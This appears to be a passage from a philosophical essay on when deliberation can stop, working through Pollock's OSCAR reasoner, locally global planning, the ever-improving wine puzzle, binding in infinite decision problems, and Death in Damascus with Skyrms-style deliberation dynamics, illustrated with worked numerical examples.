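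The warranted conclusions may still have a weaker property, called defeasible enumerability. A set A is defeasibly enumerable if a program can produce a series of provisional lists A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, such that:

- for every x in A, there is some stage n after which x is on every list;
- for every x not in A, there is some stage n after which x is on none of them.

Unlike a program listing a recursively enumerable set, which never removes an item, a program listing a defeasibly enumerable set may have to add and remove the same item repeatedly. Each item eventually stays in or stays out, although nobody knows when its status is final. Pollock compares the lists to a soap bubble that wobbles less and less as it settles into its final shape. In OSCAR's case, Aᵢ is the set of conclusions that are justified after i steps of reasoning. This set will probably include some conclusions that are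 not warranted and leave out others that are.

The stage n can be different for each conclusion, and the program cannot in general tell when it has passed that stage. If it could, it could add each conclusion to a permanent list once that conclusion had settled, and the warranted conclusions would be recursively enumerable after all.

According to its abstract, Pollock's *How to reason defeasibly* (1992) describes a reasoner that is "provably adequate" for his theory. Prakken and Horty explain that he needed a special notion of adequacy because no practical algorithm could produce all the ideally correct conclusions and no others. But if adequacy means only that the lists settle correctly in the end, it is a weak guarantee for anyone with a deadline. A program that recommended driving regardless of the question for its first billion steps, and then behaved like OSCAR, would settle on the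 same conclusions. Nora has to go to bed, so she needs to know how far to trust the recommendation she has at ten o'clock.

### Two kinds of warrant

Pollock's phrase "justification in the limit" can mean two things, which Hitchcock explains are distinguished in Pollock's 1995 book. A conclusion is warranted if the agent's actual reasoning reaches a stage from which the conclusion stays justified. It is ideally warranted if it is undefeated given every argument the agent could produce. The overview of OSCAR uses "warranted" for the second meaning. Hitchcock notes that the two are not equivalent, and simple examples show how they can differ.

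Suppose there is a good argument for a plan and infinitely many objections to it, each with a decisive reply. The program finds the first objection and withdraws the plan, then finds the reply and restores it. It does the same with the second objection, and so on forever. There is no stage after which the plan is always justified, so it isn't warranted in the first sense. But every objection has an undefeated reply, so the plan is ideally warranted.

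A conclusion can also be warranted in the first sense without being ideally warranted. Suppose the chain in Nora's table continues forever, with each argument defeating the one before it. If the program finds the arguments in order, its recommendation keeps changing. If it finds the third before the second, the fifth before the fourth and so on, it already has a reply to each objection when it finds that objection, so the train is justified at every stage. The train is then warranted in the first sense, but only because of the order in which the program found the arguments. It is not ideally warranted in either case, because the endless chain can be marked consistently in two ways, one with all the odd-numbered arguments undefeated and the other with all the even-numbered ones, and the original argument is undefeated in only one of them.

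These examples also show that the claim about settling needs a condition. The plan with endless objections is ideally warranted, but its status in the program never settles. The claim holds if only finitely many arguments bear on each conclusion, directly or indirectly, because the program will eventually have found all of them, and after that nothing can change the conclusion's status.

Ideal warrant seems the better account of what an agent's information supports, since it doesn't depend on the order of the search. Warrant in the first sense is closer to what a particular agent would end up believing. The agent can't use either one to decide when to stop, because it can't observe every later stage of its reasoning or survey every possible argument.

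### Acting before the reasoning ends

An agent whose reasoning never ends has to be interruptible, meaning it must have an answer ready whenever it needs to act. Pollock concludes that an agent with human-level intelligence must be "an infinite loop, not a finitely terminating problem solver". Such an agent can set a problem aside once it has a solution, or give the problem a lower priority, but it can never forget the problem.

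Planning works the same way. In Pollock's shorter 2007 paper, also called *OSCAR*, the agent constructs a basic plan, looks for threats (anything that would make the plan fail) and tries to repair it. The search for threats has no end, so the agent adopts the plan on the assumption that there are none. If it finds one later, it withdraws the plan and tries to repair it. An agent with its hand on a hot stove doesn't have time even for this. For such cases, as Hitchcock describes, Pollock adds "quick and inflexible" routines that work without reasoning and whose output slower reasoning can override.

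Being interruptible lets an agent stop at any time, but it doesn't make one time better than another. If Nora interrupts the program at stage three, it will recommend the train, but one step later it will recommend the car. The recommendation also depends on the order of the queue. A program that looked at the leaflet's date before its contents might never recommend the train again after stage two. Two agents with the same facts and the same amount of time could therefore decide differently because they looked for objections in a different order.

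If reasoning never ends, it is also unclear what status its conclusions have. If an agent believed something only once it had finished reasoning about it, and every earlier conclusion were just a draft, an agent like OSCAR would never believe anything and would have only drafts to act on.

Some results reached in the middle of reasoning are just steps. A student who is halfway down a column of figures and has reached 340 doesn't believe that the total is 340. Nora's conclusion at stage one is different because it answers her question, and she could act on it if she had to leave that minute. It is still an answer even though she might withdraw it later. OSCAR's justified conclusions are also provisional answers, so it seems fair to call them beliefs.

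A conclusion can also become justified very easily. At stage one, when OSCAR has found a single argument and no objections, the conclusion is already as justified as one that has survived a thousand attempts to defeat it. This may not matter for saying what the agent believes now, but it matters for whether the agent should choose yet, because a conclusion's status doesn't show how hard the agent has looked for reasons against it. Pollock's requirement of a respectable amount of reasoning is meant to cover that. A programmer could make OSCAR count the steps since a recommendation last changed. A high count might be some evidence that the recommendation has settled, but the next argument could still overturn it.

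### Problems where the reasoning does end

The enumerability result shows that no general signal of completion exists, but particular problems may still have one. Church's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all claims in first-order logic, but it is compatible with procedures that work for a great many of them.

Nora's example is a small problem, and reasoning about it does end if we restrict it a little. Suppose the program has only the four facts and four rules of inference, each of which produces one of the arguments in the table and cannot be applied again. The queue of inferences is then empty after stage four. The patent describes a version of the program for use outside an agent, which stops when this queue is empty. Here it would stop with the recommendation to drive. No defeater is left to find, so the recommendation is justified and also warranted in both senses.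 It could still be a poor recommendation, because the 8.05 may be running after all.

Reasoning about other problems ends because a short argument shows that nothing left to consider could change the answer. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to pick up the corresponding block, and every block removed earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but succeeds with a greasy one only one time in ten. There are 300 chances to press a button, and between presses one may pay $1 to look at the table.

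Most people quickly see that they should press each button once and never look. This is easy to prove. A block that is still there after one press must be greasy, so a second press is worth at most 0.1 × $100 − $2 = $8. A first press is worth $8 if the block is greasy and $98 if it is clean, or $53 on average. Replacing a second press with a first press on another block therefore never lowers the expected payoff, and there are exactly enough presses to try every block once. Looking costs a dollar and can't improve on this. Someone who has followed the argument has no reason to think further about the problem, as long as its description is correct.

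Pollock used the blocks to criticise the planning programs of his day. A full description of the probabilities, in the form those programs needed, would have required more than 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Although the problem is finite, a program that tried to work through it this way would never finish in practice.

This suggests that undecidability seldom stops ordinary people from completing their reasoning. Pollock argues that a generally intelligent agent needs all of first-order logic because its knowledge could include any part of modern science and mathematics. That is plausible for the agent as a whole, but few people need much of that logic to choose a train. Nora would run out of time even if some procedure were guaranteed to eventually answer every question she could ask. The formal result does rule out "stop when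 your reasoning is complete" as a rule for every decision. It doesn't rule out stopping rules for particular kinds of problem, or algorithms that estimate whether more computing is worthwhile.

Nora may also be able to end part of her reasoning. If she decides to drive and allows three hours for the ninety kilometres, she can stop thinking about the leaflet and the timetable, since nothing she works out about the trains could make her late. She might still want to think about the roadworks.

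## A week's plan and an ever-improving wine: no best option to find

Nora's journey was a single decision, and she could at least close part of it. A longer stretch of time is harder to plan. Suppose she gets the job and has a free week before it starts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person might easily make over 300 decisions in a week. If Nora makes exactly 300, each between two options, she has 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion plans a second, a computer would need about 6 × 10⁷³ years to evaluate them all.

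The encyclopedia uses the example of the week to illustrate Pollock's case against looking for the best plan. In *Against Optimality*, Pollock gets the same number in a different way. He imagines a simple agent that can tell situations apart by only 300 yes-or-no properties. The agent could face any of 2³⁰⁰ situations, and a plan that covered them all would need an instruction for each.

Numbers like these support the practical argument that nobody can find the best plan because nobody can survey the alternatives. Pollock also makes a logical argument that there is usually no best plan to find. If the logical argument holds as well, Nora cannot even describe an end point for her deliberation, whereas the practical argument alone implies only that she will never reach it.

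### Too many plans to survey

A large number of plans does not by itself make a problem hard. If Nora's 300 decisions were independent, she could take the better option in each, and after 300 comparisons she would have the best of all 2 × 10⁹⁰ plans. Pollock allows for something like this when he says that in a well-behaved world one instruction might cover a large class of situations. He also explains that people easily solve his problem of the 300 greasy blocks because they need to consider only the situations their chosen plan might lead to.

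The practical argument therefore depends on decisions interacting. In one of Pollock's examples, a delivery robot with a low battery has to decide whether to recharge before or after it delivers a package, and where. Before it has picked a station, recharging first looks better. But if it picks a cheap station across town, where other jobs would keep it busy all afternoon, delivering the package first may be better, so it has to make the two decisions together.

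Among 300 decisions, 44,850 pairs might interact in this way, not counting groups of three or more. The encyclopedia adds contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car won't start, which multiply the possibilities again. So the practical argument seems right for a week like Nora's. But a best plan still exists, because a finite list of plans, each with a definite expected value, must contain at least one that no other plan beats. An agent with unlimited time could find it.

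### Why plans have no best member

Pollock's logical argument begins with a case in which choosing the best single action leads to a worse result. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once may damage the springs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking the gold alone is worth 50, taking the silver alone is worth 40, and taking both in one trip is worth 75 after allowing for the risk. An agent that picks the single action with the highest expected value will overload the truck. If it has time, it would do better to make two trips, worth 90 in total. Pollock concludes that agents should choose plans, and that a single action is rational if it belongs to a rationally chosen plan.

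The obvious next step is to choose the plan with the highest expected value, and Pollock thinks that this fails too. Imagine an office robot that has to copy a document and take the copy to one of two offices. Going to office 1 is worth 10, and going to office 2, which is further away, is worth 8. (These numbers are also invented.) Recharging its battery afterwards would be worth another 5. Now compare three plans:

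- go to office 1: 10;
- go to office 2, then recharge: 13;
- go to office 1, then recharge: 15.

Under a rule that accepts a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, the robot may not simply go to office 1, because going to office 2 and recharging is worth more. It may not adopt that plan either, because going to office 1 and recharging is worth still more. Going to office 2, recharging and running another useful errand is worth more again. Since the robot can nearly always add another errand, nearly every plan has a competitor worth more, and the robot may adopt none of them. Pollock calls this result absurd and rejects the rule.

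Pollock argues that the robot can treat delivering a document and recharging a battery as one plan even though they are unrelated. Moving the gold and moving the silver are also unrelated, he points out, but the agent with the truck gets the right answer only if it can combine them.

A more promising objection is that the robot is comparing plans of different scope. A basket with more groceries usually costs more, but that doesn't mean the shop is more expensive. The robot should compare the two offices while holding everything else fixed, with recharging in both plans or in neither, and then office 1 is better each time. This seems right, and it is close to what Pollock goes on to recommend. Plans can still be compared, but the logical argument shows that a plan's own expected value is not enough for the comparison, because the result also depends on what else the agent is going to do.

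The argument does not apply to universal plans, which prescribe what an agent should do in every situation for the rest of its existence and so cannot be extended with another errand. Pollock grants that ranking universal plans by expected value is at first quite plausible, but he rejects such plans because no real agent could construct one. The logical argument therefore covers only plans of limited scope, which he calls local plans, and he needs the practical argument to show that these are the only plans real agents can make.

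Even if Nora's plan filled all 300 slots of her week, she could extend it into the following week. The best plan for the free week alone might have her spend all her savings and sleep four hours a night, which would be a poor way to start a new job. Pollock makes the same point about the small, artificial problems that researchers use to test planning programs. The best plan for a larger version of such a problem may not contain the best plan for the smaller one.

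### Locally global planning

Pollock instead proposes judging each local plan by what it adds to the agent's other plans. *Locally Global Planning* (Pollock, 2000), a workshop paper, presents an early version of this proposal. The agent keeps a master plan that combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. By Pollock's count, an agent with thirty plans of ten steps each has a master plan of 300 instructions, whereas a universal plan would have to cover at least 2³⁰⁰ cases.

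The procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a master plan M. At the very beginning it is empty.
2. Choose a possible change C, which may add plans, delete them or do both.
3. Estimate how much the change would add, which is the expected value of M with the change minus the expected value of M without it.
4. If the result is positive, make the change.
5. Go back to step 2.

Pollock calls the quantity in step 3 the marginal expected value of the change. In symbols,

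MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M),

where MΔC is the master plan after the change.

Nora might plan part of her week as follows, with invented values. Her master plan starts empty, so it is worth 0. She first considers having her car serviced on Thursday, which she values at 30, and adopts that plan. Next she considers driving to her sister's for lunch on Thursday and bringing a table she has promised her. On its own this is worth 40, so she expects the master plan to rise to 70. Then she realises the car will be at the garage. Going to lunch by train without the table is worth only 25, but it still improves the master plan, so she adopts it. Finally, she realises she could move the service to Friday. The garage charges more on Fridays, so the service would be worth 25, but she could then drive to lunch with the table.

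| Change | Value before | Value after | Marginal expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a car service on Thursday | 0 | 30 | +30 |
| Add Thursday lunch, by train | 30 | 55 | +25 |
| Move the service to Friday and drive to lunch | 55 | 65 | +10 |

Pollock lets an agent delete and add plans in one step because of changes like the last one. Nora gains only if she changes both the lunch and the service. Adding a drive to lunch while the car was at the garage would have gained her nothing, and moving the service to Friday without changing the lunch would have lost her 5.

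In the second step, Nora began by assuming that the value of the lunch would add to the value of the service. Pollock thinks that, unless she has reason to think otherwise, she may presume that one plan does not alter the probabilities or values on which another depends. Noticing that the car will be at the garage defeats this presumption. Without such a presumption, she would have to work out every interaction before she could add anything, and Pollock remarks that he would have to replan his entire life to make a sandwich.

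He sets out four assumptions under which the loop should lead to better and better master plans. Rough local plans normally have positive expected value. The values of two plans ordinarily add up when the agent combines them. Reasoning that the agent can carry out will reveal the exceptions. And the agent can often repair a conflict with a small change, as Nora did, without starting over.

The assumption about adding values seems safe for any two plans but less safe for a long list. Suppose that any two of Nora's plans have a 1 per cent chance of interfering with each other, independently of the rest. If she already has 30 plans, a new one has a 26 per cent chance of interfering with at least one of them. If she has 300, the chance is 95 per cent. She can still presume that a new plan will fit, but with so many plans she will have to spend much of her time looking for conflicts. Pollock says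 that it "remains to be seen" whether a program could search for such conflicts efficiently.

The loop also doesn't specify which changes the agent should consider. A cycling tour worth 200 might be the best thing Nora could do with her week, and replacing her whole master plan with it would be an improvement of 135. But she has to think of it first, and no series of small improvements to Thursday will bring her closer to it. Pollock suggests that agents search by working backwards from goals, asking what would achieve a goal and then what would make that possible. He calls these suggestions highly speculative and says he is not yet ready to write the program. Since he holds that writing a working program reveals what a theory leaves out, this part of his theory was still untested by his own standard.

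### A process without a target

Pollock gives two reasons why decision-making has no "precise target". First, an agent whose reasoning never terminates may keep finding better master plans without limit, in which case no master plan is the best. Second, even if one were the best, the agent could not know that it had found that plan, because its reasoning is never complete.

Like OSCAR, the agent can still act at any moment, because it always has a master plan. If the garage calls Nora for an answer after the second change, she can confirm Thursday, though she may later wish she had thought of Friday first. Someone searching for the best week would have had nothing to tell the garage, because they would still be searching.

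However, the standard a plan has to meet is very low. Pollock counts any plan that is worth more than doing nothing as acceptable until the agent finds a better one. This differs from satisficing, the policy of taking the first option that reaches a level set as good enough. On his reading, satisficing would make Nora reject a plan that fell short of that level and remain content with one that reached it, even after a better plan turned up. Under his principle of locally global planning, she may adopt her first idea as soon as she sees that it is better than an empty week. If she ought to think longer before she carries it out, the reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the requirement to do a respectable amount of reasoning. The principle ranks the changes she has thought of, but it gives her no reason to stop thinking of more.

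### The wine that never stops improving

This omission becomes serious in a puzzle from Pollock's 1983 paper "How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?", reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps getting better forever. When should we drink it?

To put numbers on the puzzle, suppose that the wine is worth n/(n + 1) if the drinker opens it on day n, that it is worth nothing if she never opens it, and that she is immortal. It is then worth 0.5 on day 1, 0.9 on day 9 and 0.99 on day 99. By waiting from day n to the next day she gains

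(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)),

which is always more than zero. Every day is therefore too early. But if she acts on this every day, she will wait forever and get nothing.

Nora's week has a best plan, in the narrow sense that a finite list must have one, but she can't find it. The wine drinker has no best option to find, even though she can work out the value of each one in her head.

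Pollock's loop seems to make matters worse. If the drinker's master plan is to open the bottle tomorrow, postponing by a day raises the plan's expected value, so she postpones. The same is true of every later plan, so she keeps improving her plan forever and never drinks the wine. Pollock requires an agent to act on its best current plan when it has to act, but the drinker is immortal and never has to. Being able to act at any time doesn't help her, because she always has a reason to wait.

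As long as the wine's value has a ceiling, the lack of a best day need not trouble her much. No day can give her more than 1, so if she drinks on day 99 she misses less than 0.01. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make this point about someone whom God lets choose how many years to live. If the value of a life increases with its length but never passes some limit, it is sensible to advise picking a very large number. If the value grows in proportion to length, no number comes close to the best, and the same advice would depend on an arbitrary threshold. They conclude that where no option is best, "What should I do?" has no single answer, although asking for two years is still better than asking for one.

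### How a limit can create a best day

Now suppose that the drinker is mortal and has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each day. If she plans to drink on day n, she must survive n days, so the expected value of her plan is

0.98ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

Waiting improves the wine but gives her another chance to die before she tastes it. Moving the plan from day n to day n + 1 is worthwhile if

0.98 × (n + 1)/(n + 2) > n/(n + 1).

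Multiplying out gives 0.98 × (n + 1)² > n(n + 2). Since n(n + 2) is the same as (n + 1)² − 1, the condition reduces to

(n + 1)² < 1/0.02 = 50.

On day 6 the left side is 49, so she should wait one more day. On day 7 it is 64, so she should drink.

| Planned day | Chance of surviving to drink it | Value of the wine | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.833 | 0.753 |
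| 6 | 0.886 | 0.857 | 0.7593 |
| 7 | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.7596 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.889 | 0.756 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.909 | 0.743 |
| 30 | 0.545 | 0.968 | 0.528 |

The wine still improves forever, as before. There is a best day to drink it only because the drinker has a limit, in this case an uncertain lifespan. An immortal would have no best day, so the drinker's limits do not merely keep her from an ideal that an immortal could reach.

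The best day also depends on how severe the limit is. With a daily survival chance of 99.9 per cent, the drinker should wait until day 31, because 1/0.001 is 1,000 and 32 is the first whole number whose square exceeds it. If she doesn't know her chances exactly, she won't know the exact best day, but that hardly matters in the original case. Day 5 and day 10 both give her more than 97 per cent of what she would get on day 7, so she mainly needs to avoid drinking at once or waiting a month.

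Not every limit creates a best option. Suppose the wine started out worth 1 and grew 3 per cent more valuable each day, without a ceiling. The expected value of the drinker's plan would then be multiplied by 0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094 for each day's delay. Waiting another day would always raise the expected value, even though she is sure to die eventually. A plan to drink after a year would have an expected value of about 30, almost all of it from the 6 chances in 10,000 that she is still alive to open a bottle worth more than 48,000. Her mortality gives her a best day only if the growing risk eventually outweighs the improvement in the wine. A fixed deadline is more reliable. If she has to leave the country on day 30 without the bottle, she has only thirty days to choose from, and one of them must be at least as good as the rest.

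A deadline can also leave Nora's problem just as hard. Her free week ends on Sunday, but she still has 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible plans for it.

### Binding oneself to a day

An immortal drinker might avoid waiting forever by committing in advance to drink the wine on a particular day. Arntzenius and colleagues mention Pollock's wine in a note as a relative of their own puzzle about postponement, in which God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends one in Hell. God renews the offer each time the man comes out of Hell. Each deal looks favourable, so he accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell.

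They develop the idea of commitment with another puzzle. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. Each piece is worth taking on its own. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so taking it cannot get her expelled. If she is going to be expelled anyway, she may as well have it. But if she takes every piece for these reasons, she will be expelled.

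Arntzenius and colleagues deny that, if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once, she must take each piece just because it is worth taking by itself. She would have to if there were finitely many combinations, because one of them would then be best. Here no combination is best, and she can reasonably take the first million pieces and leave the rest.

Suppose instead that Satan offers Eve the pieces one after another, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within an hour. If she can bind herself, that is, irrevocably commit to a future course of action, she can again settle for a million. If she cannot, and is certain that taking one piece will not influence what she does about the others, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take them all. In their view, she comes to grief because she lacks the useful ability to bind herself, not because she is irrational.

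They add that a plan she is free to revise would not help, since after a million pieces she would have a good reason to take one more. This is awkward for Pollock, because his agents hold every plan defeasibly and give it up when they find a better one. He could reply that when an agent estimates what a change of plan would add, it should include the change's effect on its later choices. If the drinker expects that postponing today will lead her to postpone forever, postponing is worth nothing and she should drink.

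That reply has limits. Suppose the immortal drinker knows what she would do on every later day if the bottle were still full. She does better to wait if she would drink on one of those days, and to drink now if she wouldn't. So she should drink on a given day exactly when she would not drink on any later day. No schedule meets this condition every day, so she can't find one that she would always have reason to follow, however well she foresees her own conduct. Suppose she would drink on day 10 and, as the condition requires, on no later day. Then she would not drink after day 11, so she should drink on day 11. And if she would not drink on any day, she should drink today.

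A timer that opens the bottle on day 99, and that she cannot reset, would solve this problem and guarantee her 0.99. But she would still have no reason to set it for day 99 when day 999 would be better, because there is no best day. The mortal drinker with a constant 98 per cent chance of surviving each day does not need the timer. When she reaches day 7, the wine is worth 0.875 to her if she drinks it at once and 0.871 if she plans to wait until day 8, so she is not tempted to wait.

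Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) examines whether the lack of a timer excuses the theory that leads Eve to disaster. He gives her pieces worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and makes expulsion worth −10. Taking everything leaves her at −9, when she could have had 0 by taking nothing. He draws a general principle from the position of Arntzenius and colleagues: a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Meacham thinks we should reject this principle.

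He also distinguishes two meanings of binding. An agent might have an extra option, like setting the timer, or the willpower to carry out its plans. He points out that willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. Such an agent cannot carry out a plan to stop after a million pieces, because stopping there would violate the theory. Eve needs the extra option, and whether she has it depends more on her circumstances than on how well she reasons.

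*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes such cases in general terms. A series of choices, each apparently in line with plausible principles, converges on a result far worse than the values along the way would suggest. For the immortal drinker, those values approach 1, but waiting forever is worth 0. This is also a reason to be wary of judging a planning procedure by whether each step is an improvement, which is how Pollock asks us to judge his.

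### Morton's objections

The philosopher Adam Morton begins his review of *Thinking about Acting* by worrying about how much work Pollock gives his agents. On Pollock's account, as Morton reads it, a traveller choosing a paperback at an airport should see each book as part of a structured plan and compare those plans against an outline plan for a large part of her life. An agent that allows for its own limits may then have more to think about than one that ignores them, perhaps more than it can manage. Morton admits that this is partly unfair. Pollock argues at each stage that the burden is manageable, and he doesn't ask the traveller to calculate the value of her life plan, only to keep to it for as long as it seems to serve its purpose.

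Morton's main objection is to this last arrangement. Any limited agent has to divide its effort between working out particular actions and examining its overall direction. Pollock's agents think carefully about the actions and only roughly about the direction. Morton compares the risk to a finely calculated voyage that ends in a disaster a better navigator would have foreseen. He doesn't treat that risk as decisive, since every compromise can go wrong in its own way. But he finds no argument in the book that this compromise is better than others, and he doubts that a best one exists.

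Nora might spend all of Sunday evening fitting the car service around lunch and never ask whether she wants the new job. Pollock could answer that his principle does not exclude the larger question. Giving up the job is a possible change to her master plan, and she should make it if it has a positive marginal expected value. He could add that a real agent has to build its master plan out of local plans because it can't construct the whole plan at once, and that he explicitly allows the best method of planning to vary with the agent and the situation. These replies explain why agents must do some detailed planning, but not how Nora should divide the evening between Thursday and the job. Morton's objection seems to stand on that point. It is also an objection about stopping, because she can't move on to the larger question until she stops thinking about the smaller one.

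Morton also objects to the way Pollock builds up his theory. Pollock shows that a limited agent would use its resources well at one stage after another, until the plans become too large to calculate and the agent must fall back on a rough overall plan. This doesn't show that the whole arrangement uses the agent's resources well because, as Morton says, a combination of maximally efficient procedures may not itself be maximally efficient. For example, an office in which every clerk works at top speed may still be slow if half of them duplicate the others' work.

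Pollock has a good answer to one version of this objection. He measures every change by its effect on the whole master plan, rather than adding up plans that look good in isolation. Nora's drive to lunch was worth 40 alone, but he would not have let her count it at 40 while the car was at the garage. But Morton is talking about procedures for thinking, and the marginal expected value of a plan does not include the time spent thinking of it. Here Pollock has to rely on his four assumptions, in particular that conflicts between plans are usually few and easy to find. In his summary of the book, he claims that feasible methods exist. Finding out whether they would serve an agent better than some simpler routine requires experiments, and he had not yet built the program that could help.

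Morton's remaining objection is that people make mistakes in intricate routines, and a routine that saves both memory and computing power, as Pollock's procedures are supposed to, may be intricate. Morton suspects that the routines that need the least computation tend to be the easiest to get wrong.

An invented example shows how this could matter. Suppose a careful routine has 20 steps and leads to a choice worth 100, while a crude one has 3 steps and leads to a choice worth 85. A person gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, and a single slip makes the result worthless. She will complete the careful routine correctly about 67 per cent of the time, so trying to follow it is worth about 67 to her. Trying to follow the crude routine is worth about 80, so it is better for her, even though the careful routine is better for anyone who follows it perfectly.

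Morton traces the disagreement to an ambiguity about what a theory of limited rationality is for. Such a theory might describe procedures that would solve our problems with reasonable effort if we followed them, or procedures that we would do well to try to follow. He thinks Pollock aims to describe the first kind but sometimes writes as if he were offering the second.

Pollock could reply that slips are failures of performance, and that his norms describe competence. But he lowered the standard of rationality because real agents have limited memory and time, and it is not clear why a limited ability to follow instructions should count for less. A better reply would draw on his account of action. According to Morton, Pollock evaluates an action by what would happen if the agent were able to try it, because agents are often unsure whether they can do what they decide on. He could likewise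 evaluate ways of deliberating by what happens when a person tries to use them. Nora would then have a reason to prefer a short routine that she can carry out when she is tired on a Sunday evening, even if a machine would do better with a longer one.

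## Death in Damascus: when each conclusion undermines itself

Nora has too many plans for her week to survey, and the immortal wine drinker has infinitely many days to choose from. Deliberation can also go on forever when the agent has only two options and knows every relevant fact. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gives an example based on an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks on his door there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Somerset Maugham used the story in his play *Sheppey*, and versions of it go back at least to the ninth century (Armendt 2019, *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*).

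Gibbard and Harper turn the story into a decision problem by supposing the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, which Death fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions of where people will be. The man can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. He will die tomorrow if the book names the city he is in then, and otherwise he will live.

If he decides on Aleppo, his decision is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so Damascus looks safer. If he decides to stay, that is evidence that the book lists Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. Nora's program changed its recommendation each time it found a new argument. The man finds no new arguments, but each conclusion he reaches changes his evidence. The predictor resembles the one in Newcomb's problem, except that here the better option depends on what the predictor has done.

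### Working through the cycle

Suppose that Death's predictions are right 90 per cent of the time, and that the man values living at 1 and dying at 0. (These numbers are invented.) Let p be the man's present probability that he will go to Aleppo. Then the probability that Death will be in Aleppo is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The book is already written, so a causal decision theorist evaluates each city by how likely Death is to be there, given what the man believes now:

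- V(Aleppo) = 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.9 − 0.8p;
- V(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

Aleppo is better if p is below 0.5, and Damascus is better if p is above it. Suppose a man always becomes certain that he will go to whichever city currently looks better. When he is certain of Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, so he switches. When he is certain of Damascus, the values are reversed and he switches back, and this repeats forever.

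A more cautious man might change p by only a quarter of the difference V(Aleppo) − V(Damascus). This difference is 1.6 × (0.5 − p), so each step takes him 40 per cent of the way to 0.5. A third man, who changes p by the whole difference, overshoots 0.5 each time, but by less and less.

| Step | Always switches | Moves by a quarter of the difference | Moves by the whole difference |
|---|---|---|---|
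| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.740 | 0.260 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.586 | 0.414 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.469 |

Whether the man's beliefs settle depends on how strongly he reacts to each result. If he changed p by 1.25 times the difference, he would swing between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. Armendt notes that sensible adjustment in continuous time always converges in this problem without swings, whereas adjustment in separate steps may need some damping. The online simulator *Deliberation Dynamics* lets users slow down an agent that fails to settle.

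### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Skyrms (1990), in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, models deliberation as an adjustment of this kind. At each stage the agent is in a state of indecision, which consists of a probability for each act it might end up performing. It then repeats two steps:

1. Work out the expected value of each act from its present beliefs.
2. Revise the probabilities of the acts in the light of those values, along with any beliefs that depend on them.

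Skyrms compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' values weighted by their present probabilities. If p is 0.9, Aleppo is worth 0.18 and Damascus 0.82, so the status quo is worth 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244. Harper (1993) explains in *Dynamic Deliberation* that a rule for revising the probabilities "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only if that act is worth more than the status quo, and raises the combined probability of all such acts.

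One of the rules Skyrms studied, which he adapted from evolutionary biology, multiplies each act's probability by its value divided by the value of the status quo. If the man starts with a probability of 0.9, he moves to 0.9 × 0.18/0.244, or about 0.664, then to 0.536 and 0.507.

When the man sees that one act is better, he has a reason to think he will end up choosing it, but he doesn't become certain that he will. He knows that his present evaluation rests on beliefs he may be about to revise.

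Deliberation reaches equilibrium when another round would leave the agent's probabilities unchanged. An equilibrium may be certainty about one act or a lasting state of indecision, as in Damascus. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that at least one equilibrium exists if the options and possible situations are finite in number and a small change in the agent's beliefs never makes a sudden difference to how it revises them. With two options, a plot of the new value of p against the old one shows why. An unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the new p equals the old. However, the agent may never reach an equilibrium. The man who swings between 0.9 and 0.1 has one at 0.5 but jumps past it each time.

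### Acting only on settled beliefs

Arntzenius and Joyce (2011, *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*) both hold that a rational agent acts on the beliefs she has at equilibrium. Joyce argues for this from a principle he calls Full Information, on which an agent should act on her evaluation of the options only if it takes into account all the freely available evidence relevant to what her acts would cause.

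He compares an agent who ignores this to a blackjack player who has seen only one of her two cards. She can calculate the odds from that card, but it would be foolish to bet on them when she can easily look at the other. Likewise, the man can easily notice that he now favours Aleppo, which is evidence about where Death will be. If he leaves at once, he ignores that evidence. Noticing which way he leans gives him no further evidence only when he is at equilibrium.

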